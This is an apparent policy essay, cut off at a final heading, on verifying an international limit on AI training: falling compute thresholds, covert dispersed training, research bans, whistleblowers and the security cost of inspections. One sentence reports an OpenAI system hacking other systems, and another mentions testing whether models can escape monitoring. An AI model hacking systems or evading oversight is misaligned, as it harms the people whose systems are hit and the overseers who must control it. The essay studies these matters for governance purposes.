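Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that AI companies probably measure their own progress every few months. Outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI places models on a common scale of capability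 and adds data on their training compute, much of which is guesswork. It then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides better data for one company, Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the compute for recent models by more than for older ones, software accounts for more of the recent progress than those estimates imply, and even the sixfold figure is too low.

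Most of these models used less than a tenth of the compute at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training, so only their licensing rules could have affected the models. They would also fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would probably have stopped nearly all of them. A covert project with about 32,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in three months.

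That number will fall. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It shows how far a compute threshold would have to fall to keep forbidding models of the same capability, and how many H100-equivalents could train such a model in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed.

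| Years from now | Threshold at threefold gains | Chips needed | Threshold at sixfold gains | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

If gains are sixfold a year, the threshold has to halve about every five months. Within two years, the covert project shrinks from a site that satellites can usually detect to one they can detect only with difficulty, if at all. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate. The MIRI draft sets that limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which would have to drop to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two. Scher and colleagues foresee that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become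 dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

The last rows of the table are probably too pessimistic. Davidson explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and gives the hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured on frontier models therefore may not apply to a project with four chips. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After such a discovery, a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule would be too high until somebody noticed the discovery.

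Kaplan's figure started an argument on the forum LessWrong about Plan A, the proposal to publish AI research while monitoring all large clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the plan is safe only while every cluster able to exploit the published methods is monitored, and suspects that this condition may already have failed. One commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumes. Another, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. If one of those took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a covert project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These are guesses by forum users, who disagree about when the plan's assumption fails, but both views put the failure within a few years.

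### Many small sites

The Covenant-72B model, trained over ordinary internet connections, shows how far dispersed training has come. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This run used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, a similar run from late 2024, but only 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP. Dispersed training on this scale would stay far below a limit that high. But under the MIRI draft, it would use almost half of the permitted 10^24 FLOP and nearly fifty times the amount that requires approval.

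A government could do better than volunteers on the internet, because it could install identical chips everywhere and lease fast connections. It could, for example, spread 10,000 H100s across a hundred sites of a hundred chips, each site small enough to cool with ordinary air conditioning. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a site would have 8 terabytes. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so each site could hold its own copy of a model with 200 billion parameters (3.2 terabytes) but not one with a trillion (16 terabytes). With compression as strong as Covenant-72B's, one site's update for the smaller model would be about 5.5 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a site would send its update in four seconds and receive the other 99 in about seven minutes.

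If the sites computed for five minutes between exchanges and then waited, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 71 days instead of 29. Better scheduling could recover some of that time. But Covenant-72B linked only about twenty copies of its model, and training tends to become less efficient with more copies. Hiding a run across a hundred sites would therefore delay it, but perhaps by only a few months, which a patient government might accept.

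Dispersal also gives inspectors more chances to find a site. If each of a hundred sites has an independent 1% chance of being discovered during the run, the probability that at least one is found is 63%. However, the sites would probably share a design and a cover story, so a disguise that worked at one would tend to work at all of them. Baker and colleagues expect dispersed training to make inspections for hidden clusters less useful, but they think it would have less effect on chip tracking and on information from staff. The developer would still have to divert 10,000 chips from the registry, and the hundred sites would need technicians, who might talk.

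### Running or copying a finished model

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. According to Radar Digital, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps mean little. Even so, a covert project that starts from a strong model could improve it a lot without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

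Running a finished model takes even less compute. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, a hundred H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could produce 50,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 1,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. The chips would fit in a shipping container, and limits on training would not apply to them. In 2025, Scher and colleagues considered this tolerable because the models available that August did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially by themselves. They warned that inspectors would find it much harder to rule out dangerous uses of an existing model than to detect the training of a new one. By November 2026, the outside evaluator METR was measuring how much AI speeds up research inside one company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October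 2026* (2026).

A developer can also train a smaller model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. A student model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what R1 took. It would not have needed approval even under the MIRI draft. But the student was already a capable model, and its original training had taken over 10^24 FLOP. Distillation takes little compute only if a covert project can start from a good existing model, and developers have already published many.

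### Lower thresholds and limits on capability

The simplest response is to lower the compute threshold regularly. Negotiators could write the reduction into the treaty, for example by dividing the threshold by an agreed factor each year unless the parties decide otherwise. A party that wanted a looser limit would then have to win a vote, not just delay one. However, each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection, and it would not remove models already trained legally under the old threshold.

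Other proposals would limit capability itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. To calculate the loss, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to pass a given limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

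Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms. However, it ignores reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that companies might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Companies also measure loss on different texts, and loss can diverge from capability. By METR's estimate, which Radar Digital reports, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not accelerated to match. Anthropic therefore prefers to combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much of the development work AI is doing, with independent evaluators inside the companies.

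Those evaluators might not be able to tell a rival state much. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Chinese officials reading the published version will be even less certain than METR, a friendly evaluator with wide access.

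Inspectors cannot test a model whose existence they do not suspect. Capability tests on declared models could still help against covert projects by showing where to set the compute threshold. If a declared model trained with 10^25 FLOP passes a test that previously required 10^26, the parties know they have to lower the threshold for everyone.

An agreement could also limit the compute that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company reduces the share it uses to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

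Dean and Larsen's basic audit would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%. The method also depends on auditors being able to distinguish capabilities research from other research in a company's logs. An audited cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms at declared sites, where most discoveries are likely to happen, and so give a covert project less to copy.

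### Forbidding research

Scher and colleagues think that none of this is enough for a halt that might last decades. If compute stays fixed and algorithms improve, capabilities rise anyway. Article VIII of their draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs
- methods of dispersed training that would allow development outside monitored sites, or that are meant to evade the thresholds
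- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor and report, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Governments also could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

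Inspectors could detect some secret research indirectly. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and follow their work.

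Research is hard to detect because a researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips, well below any threshold. Davidson's point about scale reduces this problem somewhat. If many of the most valuable ideas can be recognized only in large runs, a researcher without a large cluster cannot tell which ones work, so limits on compute also slow research. These limits would not stop someone from discovering a method that works at small scale, and a small covert project could use such a method.

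The boundary between permitted and banned research would be hard to draw. A better way to train a medical model may also improve the training of any other model, and officials would have to rule on ideas whose uses nobody knows yet. They could also change the categories later, so a doctoral student's thesis topic might be banned partway through the work.

American law offers a precedent for restricting research and shows how such restrictions can fail. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper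 published similar information. A ban on machine-learning papers would cover far more researchers, who are used to posting their results online within days.

The danger to freedom extends beyond universities, because a government that keeps lists of AI researchers and monitors their work could use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarians, but argue that unrestricted development is more dangerous because it might leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument answers people who share their forecast, but for anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or distant, the plan would mean a certain loss of liberty to guard against a speculative threat.

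Whether an agreement needs a research ban depends largely on how long it has to last. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years, which negotiators could allow for by setting a lower initial compute ceiling. Over ten years it falls by a factor of about 60 million, which no ceiling could allow for. A short pause can therefore do without a research ban, the least verifiable and most intrusive part of the MIRI draft, but a halt of decades probably cannot unless algorithmic progress slows by itself.

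### How defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme

The best historical parallel to a secret AI project may be a germ weapons programme, which needs no huge plant and uses the same equipment as medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real medical products. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people.

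Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe it. Satellite images showed laboratories, but these could also have been used to make vaccines.

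In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. He described the organisation's purpose and size, and its work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. The American and British governments confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see and denied everything.

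Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, helped organise this concealment. In December 1991 he toured American sites on a return visit and concluded that the United States had no such programme, contrary to what Soviet officials had told their own scientists. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told its government what he knew. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

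Pasechnik's account exposed the programme when satellites and a fatal accident had not, because he could explain what the buildings were for. But it came about 15 years after Biopreparat was created. Most of the 30,000 people who worked there knew only their own small part. If 1,000 knew enough to expose the programme throughout that period, the rate was one decisive disclosure per 15,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 300 well-informed staff would have a 2% chance of exposure each year. This estimate rests on a single case and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is a reason not to assume that large secrets always leak.

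### What staff could tell inspectors

Three of the six verification layers described by Baker and colleagues rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. None of these requires new technology, so parties could use them at short notice. They also protect the technical checks, since a state that tampers with chips or network taps needs engineers, who could reveal it.

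Frontier development has involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published papers and found 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. A covert project would be smaller and would choose its people for loyalty. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of disclosing the project in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 76% with 287 people and 10% with 20.

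The number of people needed will fall further as AI takes over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect some managers and data-center staff to remain. They also raise the possibility of training the AIs that do this engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government would try to remove that training, but whoever it assigned to do so could reveal the violation.

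**Protected reporting.** Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting staff see some declarations in confidence. Staff would also regularly meet inspectors in person, so that a meeting would not single anyone out and an employer could not easily block contact. The inspectorate could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. To protect trade secrets, staff would report only on agreed questions and only to inspectors.

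Whistleblower protections can easily become too narrow, as California's SB 53 shows. Late amendments reduced the number of people it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Its main protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A treaty would have to protect the technicians who move the server racks as well. The rules also have to cover the right events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when an OpenAI system hacked others.

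Interviews can reveal a violation even if none of the staff intend to disclose it. Inspectors could choose staff at random, question them separately about the same month's work and compare their answers with the logs. A group can rehearse a story, but rehearsing every detail an expert might ask about is harder. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could seriously abuse them.

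**Tracking specialists** can show that a project exists before anyone knows where it is. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Analysts could similarly look for AI researchers who stop publishing, leave their employers without naming a new one or move to the same remote town. Such signs are weaker evidence now because companies already keep much of their research secret. If 5% of 10,000 specialists took an undisclosed job each year for innocent reasons, analysts would have 500 false leads a year.

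**National intelligence** does not need the suspected state's cooperation, because spies can recruit an insider and hackers can read a project's messages. International inspectors depend on such intelligence more than their formal powers suggest. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, since few governments would let an international body do it. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. But the smaller countries could not check the evidence themselves, and either power might exaggerate it.

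### States that punish disclosure

All of these methods depend on how dangerous it is to talk. Where the state can imprison an informant or threaten a family, a reward from the inspectorate is worth little, and an employee may suspect that the anonymous channel is a trap. The same danger makes interviews less effective. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question people in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and that 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He was still only planning to hold interviews outside Iraq.

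A scientist's refusal to be interviewed by inspectors is ambiguous evidence. Later searches found no revived weapons programmes in Iraq, so most of the scientists who refused were not hiding one. They may have feared a government that punished unauthorised contact with foreigners. Inspectors will therefore accuse repressive states too often if they treat refusals as a sign of guilt, but they will learn almost nothing from those states' citizens if they ignore them.

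Between the United States and China, the methods would probably reveal more about the American side. Employees of American AI companies resign in public, talk to journalists and sue, while Chinese employees have far fewer safe ways to do so. American negotiators might reasonably object that staff reporting would expose their own companies and leave a Chinese project hidden. Even one informed witness in China would still help the United States, but it would have to rely more on its intelligence agencies there.

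American openness also has limits. A covert American project would almost certainly be classified, and an engineer who described it to a Chinese inspector could go to prison for espionage. For staff reporting to work in either country, each government would have to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws and let staff meet inspectors without a minder. The agreement could make refusing either step a violation in itself, since inspectors can see whether a government has passed the exemption and whether it allows the meetings.

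## The security cost of letting inspectors in

Inspectors who check a data center also learn things unrelated to compliance, such as where its power comes from and which government agencies use it. A rival could exploit that knowledge in a war or a technology race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because the access that would prove their compliance would also expose their weaknesses. A state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors see enough of its territory, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, cannot be the whole one.

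### Two requirements that can conflict

In their model, state B could secretly build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. Without a deal, B tries to build the weapon, and A may respond by arming or attacking. A deal would save both sides the costs of these actions. The saving, S, is the most that A can offer B as a reward for compliance.

If B cheats, it pays a cost k and gets the weapon in the current period with probability λ. A then finds out, because B has every reason to show the weapon off. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. In both cases B loses the reward. Let G be how much better off B is with the weapon than it would be if caught and punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B keeps the deal if

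[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose the saving is worth 10, cheating costs 1, an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and the weapon is worth 30. A then needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is worth 50, the minimum rises to 87.5%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum. The more A's inspectors see, the better A would do in a war or an arms race against B. Beyond some point, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and B will not open itself that far. A deal therefore needs a level of access at which

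detection needed to deter B ≤ detection achieved ≤ detection B can safely allow

If inspectors need at least 87.5% and B can safely allow up to 95%, any level in between works. If B's weapons factories hold many other secrets and it can safely allow only 60%, no level works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. B can then allow near-perfect monitoring at no risk. A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of the race. For AI, checks that protect secrets are therefore politically important as well as convenient for companies.

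However, Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that inspectors never accuse an honest party. They accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and most alarms about data centers would probably be false. They also treat monitoring as free, since inspectors cost little compared with weapons. Gan's model of an AI pause, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), includes the resources that monitoring takes but leaves out the security risk of allowing it. A pause that both countries have the resources to sustain in Gan's model might therefore still fail because one of them could not safely allow the monitoring.

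### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who build on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors there would also have learned how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the Office's sites, and captured tapes record Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

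This is good evidence of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. It is weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, because that claim assumes the United States would have left a disarmed Saddam in power.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Had France known this, it would have doubted Britain's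 promise to defend it against Germany. Allied inspectors had already shown in Germany that intrusive checks on land and air forces could work, but Germany had lost a war and could not refuse them.

The negotiations over the INF missile treaty show that the conflict between inspection and security can ease. In the first round (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the United States asked for access to a single missile factory and designed a sensor to identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. This was difficult because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is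 the real problem*.

Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these might be embarrassing but would not affect the balance of power. AI companies and intelligence agencies would have similar reasons to exaggerate the harm that inspectors could do, so negotiators should ask for specific examples.

Coe and Vaynman suspect that arms agreements became more common in the late twentieth century because satellites let states check on each other without sending in inspectors. Satellites have kept improving since then, but Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The decline must therefore have other causes, such as less desire to limit arms.

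### Where AI data centers fit

Two properties of a technology help predict how badly transparency and security will conflict. Daley takes both from later work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

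| | Few other uses | Embedded in the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos, which satellites could check | Warships, which spies could check |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel plants, which need inspectors | Anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989 |

Anti-satellite weapons show why the last combination is the worst. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Only close inspection could have settled such arguments, but it would have exposed satellites that the armed forces used for many other purposes.

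Pessimists put AI in the same group. Military AI may look like civilian AI to anyone who cannot read its code, and both are spreading into many other areas. Another article from Uppsala University (2026) points out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Daley places large clusters between the extremes because they are at least physical and easy to spot.

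The two views differ partly because they concern different rules. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to tell military work from civilian work. A ceiling on training compute applies to both, so inspectors would only need to know how much computation took place. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell army lorries from delivery vans, but the economy would have lost the vans too. A compute ceiling likewise makes violations easier to recognise by forbidding some harmless work, and a lower ceiling forbids more of it.

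Data centers therefore rate fairly well on distinguishability if the agreement limits compute but badly if it limits uses, and they rate badly on integration in both cases. OpenAI works with the weapons maker Anduril, Microsoft with Palantir and Meta with Lockheed Martin, according to Help Net Security, so inspectors at a commercial site may come across military work. Commercial secrets can also obstruct a treaty. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts. Nuclear plants are much more isolated from the rest of the economy, so states risked less by accepting IAEA inspectors than they would by opening their data centers.

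### What a rival could learn

| Secret | Checks that could expose it | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Reading training code or detailed logs | Training equally good models with fewer chips |
| Model weights | Copying saved states or repeating computations | Running the model without having to train it |
| Customers' data | Recording prompts and answers | Spying on companies and officials |
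| Military and intelligence work | Site visits, lists of users, staff interviews | Learning which projects exist and where to attack them |
| Capacity to mobilise compute | Chip counts, power readings, repair records | Estimating how fast the other side could expand, and finding its bottlenecks |

In principle, inspectors can get the facts they need without seeing weights, algorithms or customers' data. For example, a party can prove that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP without revealing how good the resulting model is. Computing capacity is harder to keep secret, because inspectors want to verify the number of chips and a rival's military planners want to know it too. A simple chip registry would disclose that number in full, even though it would reveal nothing about algorithms.

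The United States and China would also lose different things. American companies would risk losing some of their technical lead. China's government keeps more about its economy, officials and armed forces secret, so the same visit would probably give outsiders more new information there. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted them. The United States has less reason to favour inspections for AI because, although its society is more open than China's, it also has more technical secrets to protect.

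### How better analysis could make agreement harder

Daley argues that these difficulties reinforce each other. A party that worries about what its monitoring data reveals will share less of it. Its rival then becomes less sure of the party's compliance and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and makes the original worry worse.

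Better AI would speed up this cycle. Software that can find a forbidden training run in monitoring data can also combine the data with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. A rival could store the data and analyse them again with the software available in 2030, so the host has to consider inferences that nobody can draw yet. Daley concludes that better monitoring can reduce the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

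Better software can widen or narrow the room for an agreement, depending on whether it reduces the data inspectors need by more or less than it reduces the data the host can safely release. Suppose inspectors need 50 units of data to deter cheating and the host can safely release 70. If better software reduces the inspectors' needs to 30 and the safe amount to 20, an agreement is no longer possible. If the safe amount falls only to 50, the margin is still 20 units. Daley does not measure either effect.

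General advances in AI may help a rival's analysts more than they help inspectors, because inspectors look for a few known violations while analysts can search the data for anything. But better software also helps inspectors interpret satellite images, which don't require the host to release anything. Many AI secrets also go out of date quickly. If algorithms keep improving at the current pace, a laboratory's methods from 2026 will be worth little by 2030. The location of a military user or a vulnerable substation stays useful for longer, so Daley's argument is strongest for data about military sites and infrastructure.

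To slow the cycle, Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The technical body would specify in advance what each channel can reveal, test how much information leaks through repeated queries or combined sources, and limit how long anyone may store the data. Daley calls it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

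### How much a yes or no gives away

Engineers who work on verification are more hopeful. Baker and colleagues think that checks that protect secrets may be especially feasible for large-scale AI. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme for re-execution in a sealed facility, in which inspectors receive only hashes and a verdict in a format agreed beforehand. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that runs on protected hardware and answers questions about confidential files without explaining its answers. The files' owner sets how many questions the other side may ask in a given period.

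A limit on the leak is easy to calculate if every answer is a pass or a fail. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing banks' lending models, notes that each such result reveals at most one bit, so T rounds of checks on k rules reveal at most

T × k bits

Suppose an inspectorate checks ten rules at each of 100 data centers every month and learns only whether each check passed or failed. It receives at most 12,000 bits a year, or 1.5 kilobytes. At that rate, the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each (8 × 10^12 bits), would take about 670 million years to leak. The true leak is smaller because the results are predictable. If 99% are passes, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

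Even a few bits of information can be valuable. If inspectors learned each day whether a site was training a large model, 365 bits would give them the start and end of every such run that year. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as their number. Quarterly results would reveal less about a laboratory's schedule than daily ones.

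Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but adds that this does not show that leakage can be filtered across a whole regime that faces a hostile state. One gap is that inspectors who receive a "fail" need to find out why, so they will ask for logs, interviews or entry to the building. Since many alarms would be false, an honest party would sometimes have to grant this wider access, and a dishonest inspecting side could use an alarm as a pretext to demand it.

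A neutral inspectorate could keep such details from the rival. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, if both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. Scher and colleagues point to confidentiality rules backed by criminal penalties for leaks. Iraq is a bad precedent, because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams there even though they worked for the United Nations.

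Narrow disclosures should therefore make routine checks at declared sites much safer, especially for model weights and customer data. They can offer much less protection during searches for hidden sites, because inspectors may have to enter a factory, laboratory or military base whose secrets have nothing to do with AI.

### Military and intelligence data centers

Negotiators of an AI agreement have to decide whether it will cover data centers that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which raised a similar question, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that inspections of the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack and that Iran might have rejected any deal that included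 them.

The same exemption would be more dangerous for AI. Iran could not build a bomb at an unmonitored base without uranium or plutonium, and the plants that could make them were under inspection. A military data center that already has enough chips can train a forbidden model and run it without using any other site.

Its danger depends on the number of chips and the compute ceiling. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. An exempt site would therefore need a full year to reach the ceiling if it had

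- 80 H100s under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP
- 800 under 10^25
- 8,000 under 10^26
- 80,000 under 10^27

A ceiling of 10^27 would let each party keep a sizeable uninspected military data center, while a ceiling of 10^24 would exempt ten servers, which no major military would accept as its entire stock. A party could also use even a small exempt site to run existing models for cyberattacks or do forbidden research, since neither needs a large training run.

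Negotiators could define the exemption from inspection by number of chips rather than by who owns the building. Otherwise a government could exempt any data center by transferring it to the defence ministry. Each party would receive a fixed quota of uninspected chips, which inspectors would count at the gate without going inside. This would still reveal the site's location and computing capacity. The quota would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. Inspectors could judge only roughly, from the site's power and cooling, whether the party had added chips from a hidden stock.

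If the parties inspected these sites instead, managed access could protect many of the details. But the host would still have to reveal how much compute its armed forces have, and perhaps which projects they prioritize. Intelligence agencies would probably resist most strongly, and governments rely on the same agencies to judge whether a rival is cheating.

Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from other data centers and from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. This would be most useful for new commercial sites. Moving military work out of existing commercial data centers would be slower because it would require new buildings. A purpose-built military site would also be easier for an enemy to identify and attack. A defence ministry might therefore prefer to remain one of many customers in a commercial data center, which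 would make that data center harder to open to inspectors.

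## Whether cheating pays in a race

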